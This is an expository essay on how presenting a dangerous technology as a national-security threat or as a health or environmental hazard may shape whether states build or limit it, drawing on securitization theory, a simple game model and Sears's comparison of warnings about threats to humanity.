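# Presenting a dangerous technology as a national-security threat or as a public-health or environmental hazard

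## What it means to present a danger as a security matter

A physicist, minister or campaigner who warns about a dangerous technology can usually describe the danger in more than one way. They can present the technology as a matter of national survival, with a rival state on the other side, or as a source of harm to people or nature, of the sort that governments reduce with rules. This choice may affect whether states go on to build the technology or restrain it, and scholars of communication, international relations and public policy have studied parts of that question for decades, in work on weapons, pollution and disease. Artificial intelligence has recently revived interest in it. A recurring claim is that presenting a technology as a security matter puts it under the control of defence establishments, which build it, while presenting it as a health or environmental hazard puts it under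 the control of regulators, who limit it.

Some famous cases seem to fit the claim. Its terms need careful definition, though, because it is easy to state the claim so loosely that no case could count against it.

### Frames

Communication researchers call a way of presenting an issue a *frame*. Several disciplines had used the word loosely before Entman (1993), in *Framing*, tried to define it. Entman says that to frame something is to pick out some of its aspects and make them more noticeable or memorable, in a way that favours a particular definition of the problem, account of its cause, moral judgment or remedy. Entman's example is American news during the Cold War. Reporters treated a civil war abroad as a problem, traced it to communist rebels and judged it to be atheistic aggression. That description was most of their case for the remedy, which was American support for the other side.

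We can define a frame slightly more narrowly to compare technologies, as a way of presenting an issue that selects its cause, its victims and the appropriate response. A speaker using a *security frame* presents a technology as a matter of national survival, usually against a rival state. One using a *health or environmental frame* presents it as harmful to people or nature and calls for rules to reduce the harm.

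Framing can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain programme. Only 22 percent chose it when the same outcomes were described as deaths (400 for certain, or the same gamble).

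Changing from a health frame to a security frame brings different considerations to mind, whereas that result came from restating the same facts in other words. Entman also reports a more relevant survey finding. A majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Health frames are therefore not always the milder option, since here the public-health wording went with support for compulsion.

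Frames also matter for what they leave out. According to Entman, American political leaders argued before the 1991 Gulf War over whether to fight soon or to try sanctions first and probably fight later. Hardly any of them proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news and the public had little occasion to consider it. People can still resist a frame. Someone with firm convictions about civil liberties may reject mandatory testing however a pollster words the question. Entman also states that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anybody.

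### The Copenhagen School's vocabulary

Security frames have their own theory, which came out of a peace research institute in Copenhagen where Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver worked at the end of the Cold War. Many of their colleagues wanted to extend the word "security" beyond armies and borders to cover poverty, human rights or the environment, but Wæver was wary of this. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998), which gave the Copenhagen School its standard form, examines how people come to treat a problem as a threat rather than which problems really are threats.

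Their answer starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that people sometimes do things by speaking. A person who says "I do" at a wedding is entering a marriage, not describing one. Wæver argues in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that calling something a security problem works in a similar way. By applying the word "security" to a problem, a representative of the state claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it."

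E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, illustrates the parts of the theory with President François Hollande's response to the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015.

- The *securitizing actor* is whoever declares that something faces a threat to its survival, in this case Hollande. Heads of state have an advantage here, but the 1998 book also allows for bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups, as Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, note.
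- The *referent object* is the thing that the actor presents as threatened and in need of protection. Hollande spoke of France as a country of liberty. In other cases it might be an economy, a religious community or an ecosystem.
- The *existential threat* is what endangers the referent object. Hollande named an army of jihadists that had put France at war.
- The *audience* is the group whose agreement the actor needs. The French public was one audience and parliament another; parliament extended the state of emergency within a week of the attacks.
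- The *extraordinary measures* are what the audience's agreement makes possible: here the state of emergency itself, which gave the security forces controversial powers inside France.

*Securitization* is the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies extraordinary measures. An attempt to persuade the audience of this is a *securitizing move*, and it remains only a move if the audience is not persuaded. The distinction is important in the history of technology because people have often warned governments of mortal dangers and the governments have done nothing.

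Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place issues on a range from non-political to political to securitized. Governments leave non-political issues alone. They make decisions and spend money on political issues under the usual procedures, with the usual arguments. On securitized issues, leaders claim permission to go beyond those procedures. An issue's place on the range depends little on how many victims it has. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of road deaths, which far outnumber deaths from terrorism in a typical year but which governments handle through ordinary law. Issues can also move back towards the middle, which the school calls *desecuritization*. Its founders generally preferred this because they thought emergency politics left too little room for dissent.

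Securitization does not require an enemy. A campaigner who demands emergency powers to save the climate is making a securitizing move, even though no rival state is involved. "Security frame", which does involve a rival state, is therefore a narrower term than "securitization", and it will often matter which one a piece of evidence concerns. Later scholars added further terms. *Macrosecuritization* covers threats to something larger than a nation, such as humanity. *Riskification*, Olaf Corry's term, covers diffuse risks that call for precaution and have no enemy to defeat.

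The theory is imprecise about the audience that must accept a threat, which affects how the theory can be tested. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, point out that the 1998 book has only a vague criterion for acceptance: the argument must gain "enough resonance" to make emergency measures defensible. There can also be more than one audience. Tony Blair took Britain into Iraq in 2003 with Parliament's formal approval but without the public's moral support. One scholar whose work they review proposes treating a change in policy as the sign that an audience has accepted a threat. But this can't be used to test whether frames change policy, because it makes "securitization changes policy" true by definition. A fair test needs separate evidence of acceptance, such as votes, polls or private records.

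The word "extraordinary" is also loose. Floyd's *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* offers a workable rule for liberal democracies: a measure is ordinary if existing, non-emergency law already permits it. But under this rule, funding a new missile through the annual defence budget is ordinary. After a technology is described in security terms, a state could therefore give it to the armed forces and build it in quantity without securitizing anything in the strict sense. The claim about building and limiting does not depend on the strict sense, so the absence of extraordinary measures is not enough reason to reject it.

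### One fire, told twice

On 1 November 1986, a warehouse belonging to the chemical company Sandoz caught fire at Schweizerhalle, near Basel. It held about 1,250 tonnes of pesticides, solvents, dyes and other materials (Giger 2009, *The Rhine red, the fish dead*). Most of the stock burned. Much of the rest entered the air, soil and groundwater, or was washed into the Rhine by water from the fire hoses.

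An account of the Schweizerhalle fire as pollution focuses on damage to the river. In the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Schweizerhalle*, a fishery warden reports more than a tonne of dead grayling, nearly all the eels die along some 400 kilometres of river, and waterworks as far away as Holland stop drawing drinking water from the Rhine. This account attributes the damage to a hazardous store with poor protection against accidents, and the response follows from that cause. A year after the fire, the international commission for the river began a clean-up programme, and Switzerland adopted an ordinance on major accidents. According to the same office's *30 Years After the Schweizerhalle Chemical Accident (Sandoz Accident)* (2016), the ordinance sets out how companies that use dangerous substances and their inspectors are to work together.

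In November 2000, Vincent Cannistraro, a former senior CIA official, alleged on German television that agents of the Stasi, the East German secret police, had set the fire on the orders of the Soviet KGB to draw attention away from the Chernobyl disaster six months before. In this version, the same dead eels and closed waterworks are the result of an attack by a hostile state, the victim is Switzerland as much as the river, and the response falls to detectives and counter-intelligence officers. Swissinfo reported that the police were considering a new investigation. The earlier one had closed in 1992 without firmly establishing a cause, according to The Irish Times' *Stasi accused of Swiss disaster*. No evidence of sabotage has come to light since the broadcast.

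Only intent differed between the versions. Wæver emphasises intent in his discussion of the environment. Diplomats and soldiers have practised security as a contest of wills, in which one side tries to impose itself on another. Environmental harm is mostly unintentional, which makes it no less serious but means that a defence ministry has no opponent to deter.

The fire is a good illustration but weak evidence. The sabotage story appeared fourteen years after the fire, when the safety rules already existed, and it led to talk of a police inquiry, not to any emergency. It was hardly a securitizing move. The pollution story did not transform European policy either. Wilhelm finds in *Tchernobâle reappraised* that the accident put the environmental costs of industrial disasters at the centre of public debate only briefly, and that European governments remained ambivalent about technological risk.

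### What regulators have to work with

Regulators usually control a hazard with some mixture of five tools. An *exposure limit* caps how much of a substance may reach people or the environment. In most American workplaces, for example, the air may contain no more than one part per million of benzene, averaged over an eight-hour shift. *Licensing* requires an operator to get permission before starting, and officials can revoke the license if the operator misbehaves. *Testing before sale*, familiar from medicines, requires the manufacturer to show that a product is acceptably safe before anyone can buy it. *Liability* makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make firms careful. Finally, a government can impose a *ban*, as the European Union did with asbestos.

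Only a ban is meant to end a product or a use. The other measures let the technology continue under conditions, and may help it spread, since customers who would never buy an untested drug will take a licensed one. Regulators mostly make things safer rather than stop them, and how much they restrain a technology depends on how strict the conditions are.

Defence establishments have their own tools, such as research money, procurement, secrecy, export controls and intelligence work. They also have arms-control treaties, which diplomats and officers negotiate for reasons of national security and which can restrict a weapon severely. People who make the claim tend to overlook these treaties.

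### From the words to the outcome

The claim that frames decide what happens to a technology is really three claims in a row:

1. The frame affects which institution takes charge.
2. The institution affects which tools the government uses.
3. The tools affect what happens to the technology.

Wæver comes close to saying that the way a problem is framed affects which institutions handle it. He writes that securitizing a problem tends to lead people to think in terms of threat, defence and often "state-centered solutions". He quotes Richard Moss's warning that governments respond to organised violence by empowering military and intelligence bodies, and that the same logic would lead them to use centralised regulatory agencies against environmental threats. Moss thought both kinds of centralised response were poorly suited to most environmental problems, especially global ones.

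Public policy scholars have a similar idea under other names. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones distinguish a *policy image*, how people portray a policy, from a *policy venue*, the institution with jurisdiction over it. They argue that the interaction between the two helps to explain both long periods of stability and sudden change. *Nuclear Energy* (2006), a working paper that applies their model to fifty years of civil nuclear power in Britain, finds some support for it but also weaknesses. A new image may bring in a new institution, but an institution that already has jurisdiction over an issue will also describe it in terms that suit itself. When a defence ministry describes a technology in the language of defence, the reason may be only that the ministry already had jurisdiction.

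The link between institution and tools looks stronger, because organisations tend to do what they have the staff and legal powers to do, though the arms-control treaties remain an exception. Tools don't always have the effects expected of them. An exposure limit can be so lax that no factory has to change anything, and an export ban can lead a rival to develop its own supply.

The whole claim requires every link to hold. If, for illustration, each link held in two cases out of three, independently of the others, the full chain would hold in about three cases out of ten. Something outside the chain might also explain both the security framing and the outcome. If a technology is useful in war, officials are likely to describe it in security terms and also likely to build it, and they might have built it whatever anyone had called it. Evidence that frames matter therefore has to come from cases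 where the frame varied but military usefulness varied little or not at all.

The last link ends in one of three outcomes. A state *builds* when it develops the technology. It *denies* when it keeps the technology from rivals, for example through export controls. It *limits* when it accepts restrictions on itself, which should include restrictions on its own companies. Denying and limiting are the easiest to confuse because both involve rules and prohibitions, but they differ in whose conduct the rule restrains. A government may also do none of these things and let private firms carry on, as often happens after health warnings, and this ought to count as a failure to limit.

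One policy can have several outcomes at once. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, member states give up chemical weapons, which is a limit. They also agree not to transfer the most dangerous chemicals to states outside the treaty, which is denial. Each state may still keep up to a tonne of the most tightly controlled chemicals for permitted purposes, including developing protection against chemical attack.

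## Theory: how a frame could decide whether a technology is built or limited

Suppose chemists discover a powerful new explosive that an army could use, but making it poisons people who live near the factory. Ministers could truthfully describe the explosive as a military matter or a health matter. If they choose the military description, securitization theory gives reasons to expect four steps that end with the state making large amounts of the explosive.

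### From a rival to a budget

Once the government names a rival, the main danger is that another state will get the explosive first, and the people near the factory become a secondary concern. Wæver gives a similar warning about the environment. Thinking in terms of security, he argues, encourages people to divide the world into us and them and look for threats abroad, so they pay less attention to the harm they do themselves.

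Defence bodies then gain authority, since they know most about the rival. In *Variations of riskification*, a study of how four European cities are adapting to climate change, Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) note that when a subject is securitized, political executives and security agencies control it through procedures that outsiders find harder to follow.

Secrecy follows, because anything published about the explosive might help the rival. It also narrows the debate at home. Toxicologists outside the programme can't check the figures on poisoning, and legislators can't ask about alternatives they have never heard of. The health argument can go unmade without anyone deliberately suppressing it, because the people who would make it aren't part of the discussion.

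By this stage the natural response is to buy equipment, because armed forces are used to dealing with rivals that way and most of the officials still in the discussion work for them. *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?*, a 2013 paper from the ClimaSec project, raises the same worry about the climate, that security language may help to justify bigger military budgets without addressing the causes of the problem. Once the equipment is being built, the rival can see the new factories and start building too, which seems to confirm that it was a threat all along. Wæver draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who argued that each side's efforts push the other towards an extreme.

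Under the health description, doctors trace illness to fumes from the factory, and a regulator takes charge. The regulator has to justify its decisions, so evidence about doses and deaths tends to become public, and the natural response is a rule about fumes. This process can also stall if the manufacturer disputes the evidence for years or the regulator lacks the power to close a plant.

None of the steps is inevitable. Generals might decide that the explosive is too unstable to store, or that a treaty with the rival would be cheaper than a race. Barquet and colleagues also report the criticism that theorists have assumed securitization "sweeps" into a policy area regardless of what is already there. Several ministries may share responsibility, so that none can take over. A country's past experience of a danger may make people quick or slow to accept a new warning about it. Established industries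 may resist. A government that already licenses explosives factories through its labour ministry is therefore less likely to hand everything to the army than one with no rules.

### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver prefers desecuritization mainly because the people who run the state decide what counts as a security problem, and they can use the label to gain control of an issue. During the Cold War, the communist governments of Eastern Europe treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a threat to the system's survival, which gave them a pretext for repression.

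Western advocates of détente responded by trying to make those governments less afraid. Willy Brandt's policy towards the East, as Wæver describes it, was to stabilise the status quo in order to overcome it. By removing some of the threats the regimes perceived, the West also removed some of their excuses. Wæver sums up the aim as "less security, more politics!" He thinks détente softened the regimes before 1989, though they collapsed largely because their own elites had lost confidence.

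Brandt could give communist leaders less to fear, so he didn't need to persuade them that their fears were silly. A state might similarly desecuritize our explosive by reducing what it would lose if its rival had the explosive, perhaps with better shelters or an inspection agreement.

On the environment, Wæver favours a suggestion by his Copenhagen colleague Barry Buzan. Buzan would rather have producers, consumers and tax officials count environmental costs than give the state emergency powers "derived from an analogy with war."

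### Deudney on armies and pollution

The political scientist Daniel Deudney made a more detailed argument about institutions in *The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security* (1990), which opposed redefining national security to include the environment. By 1990 several American writers, among them Jessica Tuchman Mathews, wanted this redefinition. The idea lasted, and in *Reading Old Magazines* (2009) the think tank CNAS traces its Natural Security Program to that first wave of writing.

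In a shorter version published in 1991, Deudney noted that the new language was already affecting spending. Congress had just adopted a $200 million proposal by Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, to use military facilities for environmental monitoring and research. Deudney thought this was a mistake because violence and environmental damage have so little in common. Like Wæver, Deudney pointed out that environmental damage is mostly unintentional. Pollution also crosses borders, and polluters and their victims often live in the same country.

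The last difference Deudney describes is in how the work is organised. Military organisations are secretive, hierarchical and centralised, and they train their staff "to kill and destroy." Repairing the environment means changing how people build houses, farm, treat waste and design factories. Almost everyone has to take part in that, and an army has no obvious way to bring it about.

Supporters of the security label could reply that it at least creates urgency. Deudney agrees, but doubts that the urgency lasts long enough to change habits, and thinks that crash programmes are often bad. The energy crisis of the 1970s, for example, led to a synthetic fuels programme that Deudney calls a white elephant. The label might also direct people's anger abroad, and Americans could worry more about deforestation in Brazil than about reversing centuries of it in North America. The policy analyst Levy,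 whose argument appears in The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?*, adds that a security alarm might make action harder by drawing attention to its costs as well as to the problem.

Deudney makes a strong case for expecting armies to be bad at reducing diffuse harm, such as pollution from millions of homes and farms, but the case is weaker for a technology that only a handful of factories can produce. A centralised, hierarchical organisation may be quite good at guarding a few sites, and its secrecy is useful if publication would let others copy the process. The argument also does not show that armies will build whatever comes under their control.

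### Treating a danger as a risk

Wæver and Deudney mostly contrast security with ordinary politics. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argues that a third category, riskification, lies between them. Some scholars had suggested that governments were now securitizing merely possible dangers and making emergency measures permanent. Corry thinks this conflates securitization with riskification. Securitizing an issue means pointing to a direct cause of harm, such as an enemy about to attack, while riskifying it means pointing to the conditions that make harm possible and calling for long-term precaution.

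With our explosive, a direct cause of harm would be a rival's bomber carrying it. The conditions that make harm possible might include large stores near houses and badly trained staff. A government can try to deter the rival from attacking, but a storage accident involves no adversary to deter, so the government can only move the stores, train the staff and leave a margin for error.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a study of American statements about AI, sets out the differences in a table adapted from work by Mark Rhinard of Stockholm University and colleagues. Here is the table in slightly plainer words.

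| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers describe the issue | Something will directly harm, and may destroy, a thing we value | Conditions exist that could lead to harm | People can measure, adjust and manage the issue |
| What they call for | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance with other goods |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions, including safety margins | Trade-offs |

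A coastal town that fears flooding might take any of these approaches. It could declare that the sea threatens its existence and suspend the planning laws to build a wall. It could model future floods and require floors in all new buildings to be half a metre higher. Or it could weigh the cost of a wall against the cost of a school and accept some flooding.

The risk approach looks like the best route to a limit, because it calls for precaution without needing an enemy. But precaution can turn into routine management that leaves the underlying activity alone. Barquet and colleagues studied Dordrecht, Halmstad, Stavanger and Bergen, using planning documents and interviews with officials and experts. The cities handled the risk somewhat differently, but in all four, specialists' models and monitoring tended to take the politics out of climate change, which the researchers thought might hinder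 more innovative strategies. *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found risk-oriented securitization in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, though officials there presented it as "business as usual." Both studies are only a rough guide to how governments would treat a technology, because they concern adaptation to bad weather, which governments cannot ban.

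Dramatic language doesn't guarantee exceptional measures either. Methmann and Rothe's *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) finds that discussions of climate change often use apocalyptic images but usually lead to more risk management instead. Oels reports that existing research found climate-security language had a negligible effect on policy, but points to other studies, influenced by Michel Foucault, that did find a change in international climate policy.

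### When humanity is the thing under threat

Someone who wants the urgency of security language without a rival state can say that the technology threatens everybody, which is called a macrosecuritizing move. The Copenhagen School had doubted that such moves would have much success. In its view, nations and similar groups dominate security politics because they easily see each other as threats, while people who speak for individuals or the whole world struggle to find an audience. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, asked whether this view overlooked something.

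Macrosecuritization is their idea that one large threat can organise many smaller ones beneath it. During the Cold War, for example, governments fitted local quarrels into a global struggle between two ways of life. *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a book about how China has aligned itself with global security discourses, covers the Cold War, opposition to nuclear weapons and climate change.

A referent object larger than a nation can therefore be used to justify either building a technology or limiting it. People who said that communism threatened the free world were giving a reason to build bombs, while people who said that bombs threatened humanity were giving a reason to limit them. The two arguments differ in whether they attribute the danger to a state.

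An appeal on behalf of humanity also has to persuade national governments, because no world parliament can declare a world emergency. For those governments, accepting the appeal may mean giving up means of national defence. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far. A speaker who says that humanity's time may run out also, in effect, questions the system of sovereign states. According to Uchaev and Kvartalnov, officials who work within that system tend to "eternalize" the danger instead, treating it as something humanity can live with indefinitely.

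That standard of success is demanding. A government can sign a treaty that limits a weapon without agreeing that humanity's survival overrides its own defence, so a failed macrosecuritization may still leave some limits behind. But delay is dangerous. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the atomic bomb as a warning about how states adopt a technology that endangers everyone's existence and then become locked into it.

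### A game between two states

A simple game shows how much a government has to fear a rival before it builds something harmful. Two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to build the explosive.

- A state that builds gains *g*, which covers ordinary benefits such as cheaper mining.
- Each state that builds inflicts harm *h* on both states, including itself.
- If only one state builds, it gains a lead worth *L*, and the other loses *L*.

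If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, neither has a lead and each suffers the harm twice, so each gets *g* − 2*h*.

If the other state restrains itself, a state gets *g* + *L* − *h* from building and 0 from restraint. If the other state builds, it gets *g* − 2*h* from building and −*L* − *h* from restraint. The payoff from building minus the payoff from restraint is *g* + *L* − *h* in both cases, so a state does better by building, whatever the other does, exactly when *g* + *L* exceeds *h*.

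Let *g* be 2 throughout.

| | Neither builds | Only one builds | Both build | What each state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 0, *h* = 3 | 0 each | builder −1, other −3 | −4 each | restrains itself |
| *L* = 5, *h* = 3 | 0 each | builder 4, other −8 | −4 each | builds |
| *L* = 5, *h* = 9 | 0 each | builder −2, other −14 | −16 each | restrains itself |

In the top row a lead is worth nothing, and neither government wants to harm its own people for a gain of 2. In the middle row, which is a prisoner's dilemma, both states build and end at −4, although both would have preferred 0. In the bottom row the harm is so great that even a valuable lead doesn't justify building.

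No government knows *L* or *h* before it decides, so it relies on estimates, which a frame could change. Someone using a security frame tries to raise the government's estimate of *L*, while someone using a health frame tries to raise its estimate of *h*. A frame could also change whose estimates count, since a defence ministry will probably think harder about the lead and a health ministry about the harm.

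A health warning can convince governments of a technology's harm without changing whether they build it. Suppose that *L* is 5 and both governments correctly raise their estimate of *h* from 3 to 6. They still build, because 2 + 5 exceeds 6, and they end at −10 each. Neither stops until its estimate of *h* exceeds 7.

The two frames may also need different amounts of persuasion. A government that is sure *h* is 3 but unsure whether *L* is 0 or 5 does better on average to build if it thinks the chance that *L* is 5 is more than one in five. A government that is sure *L* is 5 but unsure whether *h* is 3 or 9 should hold back only if it thinks the chance that *h* is 9 is more than two in three. In this example, a speaker with a security frame only has to raise a serious doubt, while one with a health frame has to be fairly convincing. Other numbers would give other thresholds, and some would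 favour the health frame.

The game also suggests why security arguments sometimes lead to limits. In the middle row, both states would gain from a binding agreement not to build. Suppose they play repeatedly, can see what the other did last time, and threaten to build forever if the other breaks the agreement. A state that cheats gains 4 once and then loses 4 in every later round. Restraint can therefore hold even if both governments keep thinking about their rival, as long as each state cares at least half as much about each round as about the one before it.

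Denial is even more tempting. If one state can build the technology and prevent the other from doing so, its payoff rises from −4 to 4, twice the improvement that a treaty offers. The rival's payoff falls from −4 to −8, so it has a strong incentive to evade the controls.

### Is the frame doing the work?

One objection is that *L* may be real, and military usefulness may explain both the security frame and the decision to build. The frame would then only reflect what competent officials already knew.

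The strength of this objection depends on how easily governments can find out what *L* is. When both states build, neither has a lead, so *L* doesn't affect the result. Two governments that wrongly believe a lead is worth 5 will both build and get −4 each. That outcome doesn't show them whether they were right, so they can stay wrong for as long as the race lasts. But if *L* really is 5 and one government restrains itself because it thinks *L* is 0, it gets −8 when its rival builds, instead of the −4 it would have got by building too. So talking a government out of a security frame isn't automatically safer.

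Other critics accept that language matters but think the Copenhagen School overstates the speaker's influence. Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that securitization depends on the audience, the context and the speaker's power. The same warning about the explosive will persuade more people in the week after a border clash than in a quiet year. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, also considers the theory too narrow, because it concentrates on what dominant actors say at one moment and on how they designate threats.

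The Paris School, a group of researchers closely associated with the French scholar Didier Bigo, studies how the daily work of bureaucracies, rather than dramatic speeches, turns problems into security issues. Police forces, intelligence agencies and private contractors compete to define problems in ways that suit what they already do. The army might buy our explosive because a procurement office has a budget for explosives, and an official might write the speech about the rival afterwards to defend the purchase.

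The environmental case gives some support to the Paris School's account, in which the institution comes before the frame. Wæver observes that security establishments, which had been suspicious of wider definitions of security in the 1980s, began to embrace them after 1989, partly to stay relevant and keep their analysts in work. The Environmental Peacebuilding Association's *Climate Change and National Security Strategies* asks whether governments define climate change "to be the nail to their hammer." It finds that national security strategies often chose the wrong policies and that civil ministries had better ones. This finding fits the Paris School's account, but it would fit equally well if the frame had led each ministry to its policy, so it can't show which came first.

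Rita Floyd disagrees with the Copenhagen School about whether securitization is usually bad. Floyd argues that it can be morally justified if the threat is real, the thing it threatens deserves protection and the response is appropriate. E-International Relations' *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security* uses Floyd's definition of a real threat as one that endangers survival whether or not anyone has noticed it. If *h* really is 9 and ordinary politics is too slow to respond, an emergency ban on the explosive might be the best policy available. *Progressive and Regressive Securitisation* notes that most scholars have concentrated on the damage securitization does to democratic debate. Some scholars, however, see benefits, such as getting a neglected problem onto the agenda.

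Floyd's conditions are sensible, but a government in a hurry may find it hard to check whether it has met them. Secrecy makes this worse, because it keeps out the people most likely to notice a mistake. That is a good reason to make ordinary politics the default, as Wæver prefers, while allowing exceptions.

### Who speaks for humanity?

A humanity-wide frame seems to avoid the worst feature of a national one, since there is no rival state to race against. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, argues that human-made dangers that could end civilisation count as security threats because security has always meant protecting something's survival, in this case humankind's. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, think this shift from nation to humankind is much riskier than it looks.

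Hobson and Corry object that "humanity" hides large differences in who creates extreme risks and who suffers from them. Powerful states have also used violence in humanity's name, sometimes against people they did not count as fully human. Hobson and Corry distinguish threats from risks, and argue that if governments may take emergency measures against anything that might make a catastrophe possible, they may do almost anything. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to surveillance and pre-emptive policing of the whole planet. They also doubt that security policy can move beyond its usual focus on the nation, and they fear that a "global security elite" would end up serving the strongest states.

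The best reply is that this objection fits some proposals better than others. Sears, who later compared historical appeals of this kind, proposed relying on resilience and mutual restraint, with nation states and global institutions as the main actors. Lewis-Jones, in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, similarly proposes a "common security" arrangement among the great powers. Neither plan depends on a world police force. And if campaigners stopped speaking for humanity, governments would still talk about security in national terms, which is what leads to the race.

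The reply works only if the restraint is mutual. If great powers invoke humanity to forbid everyone else to build the explosive but keep their own stocks, Hobson and Corry would be right about them. Great powers do accept a limit when they let foreign inspectors into their own factories, but even then they will probably have written the rules to suit themselves, so part of the criticism still holds.

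### What theory alone cannot show

The game's result depends on the value we assume for *L*. A race needs a security frame to start if *L* is 0 but not if *L* is 5, and the theory doesn't show which value is closer to the truth for any real technology. The game also treats each state as a single decision-maker, although a defence minister and a health minister may hold quite different estimates, and the outcome may depend on which of them the head of government trusts.

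The order of events could help to distinguish between the explanations. If frames change beliefs, officials' private estimates of a weapon's value should rise after the public language changes, without any new military information. If the Paris School is right, the defence bodies should have had the money and the staff before the speech. If *L* is real and officials can see it, changing the description should make little difference. Historians can sometimes check these predictions in archives, though officials who want to build a weapon have a motive to exaggerate its value even in secret memos.

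## Comparative history: when governments treated a danger as a threat to humanity

People have warned governments since at least 1945 that humanity might destroy itself, so the theory can be checked against history. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, compared ten such warnings to find out why states so rarely do enough about them. He defended his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023). According to *Nathan Sears*, a tribute from a Cambridge researcher, he hoped to turn it into a book, but he died in a fire in Montreal the following March.

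### Ten warnings

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies the dissertation to AI, quotes Sears's definition of failure. Macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". The essay lists the ten cases and names four as successes or partial successes, leaving six failures.

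| Case | What the people giving the warning wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | States to give them up | Full or partial success |
| Nuclear proliferation | No more states with nuclear weapons | Full or partial success |
| Nuclear winter | Smaller arsenals, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests | Full or partial success |
| Ozone hole | An end to the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Full or partial success |
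| Atomic energy in the 1940s | An international body in charge of it | Failure |
| Global warming | Lower emissions | Failure |
| Nuclear prohibition | A ban on nuclear weapons for every state | Failure |
| Artificial intelligence | Restraint by the leading states | Failure |
| Climate emergency | Much faster cuts in emissions | Failure |
| Biodiversity loss | Protection for species and habitats | Failure |

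Sears's explanation is agreement or rivalry among the great powers. According to the dissertation's abstract, in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the great powers decide between them whether humanity faces an emergency. Their leaders hear two competing stories, "humanity securitization", in which the danger threatens everyone, and "national securitization", in which a rival threatens the nation. The second is roughly what happens when an audience accepts a security frame. Leaders who accept the national story fear the rival more than the weapon.

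A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva criticizes securitization theorists for leaving it unclear why some warnings resonate and others are ignored. Sears argues that which story wins depends on how stable the balance of power is, on the influence and interests of the domestic groups telling each story, and on what leaders believe about the threat. Work of this kind was overdue, since *Twenty-five Years of Securitization Theory* (Baele and Jalea, 2021) reviewed 171 papers and found that other efforts in the field had not kept up with its rich theoretical development.

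Part of the finding follows from the definition, though. A response to nuclear weapons can hardly be sufficient if the states that own most of them refuse to take part, so great-power agreement will look central whatever happened. In a separate paper, Sears defined a great power as a state whose capabilities threaten humanity's existence, and counted three: China, Russia and the United States. Under that definition, it is close to a truism that the great powers have to agree before the danger goes away. By contrast, evidence could disprove the claim about stories, that great powers fail to agree *because* their leaders think in terms of the nation.

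The definition also combines two kinds of failure. Governments may never accept that humanity is in danger, or they may accept it and then do too little. A better frame might help with the first but probably not with the second.

People also disagree about which cases count as successes. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, who hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, would presumably move non-proliferation and nuclear winter to the failures, leaving two successes out of ten. *Against Aschenbrenner* is not quite consistent about climate change, leaving it off the list of successes but later saying that experts had some success in macrosecuritizing it. Sears's abstract describes all three cases studied in depth as "macrosecuritization (failure)", including the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which *Against Aschenbrenner* counts as a success.

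Non-proliferation is an odd sort of success. Under the 1968 treaty, five states kept their nuclear weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. The superpowers agreed to negotiate in good faith about disarmament, but for them the treaty was mainly a way to deny the weapons to others, so they could support it for reasons of national interest.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023), in *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?*, write that the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which promoted the 2017 prohibition treaty, has focused on the illegality, immorality and human suffering of nuclear war rather than on extinction. If so, its framing was closer to a health frame. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, but this is weak evidence about whether appeals to humanity's survival work if the campaign seldom made them.

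### The warning of 1939

Following one case closely helps show how a frame affected a decision, which ten disputed codings can't do. The atomic bomb has the longest documentary record, beginning with a warning about Germany.

In early 1939, soon after German chemists discovered that uranium atoms could split, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. He was trying to deny others this knowledge before anyone knew whether a bomb would work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Grace's assessment that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best.

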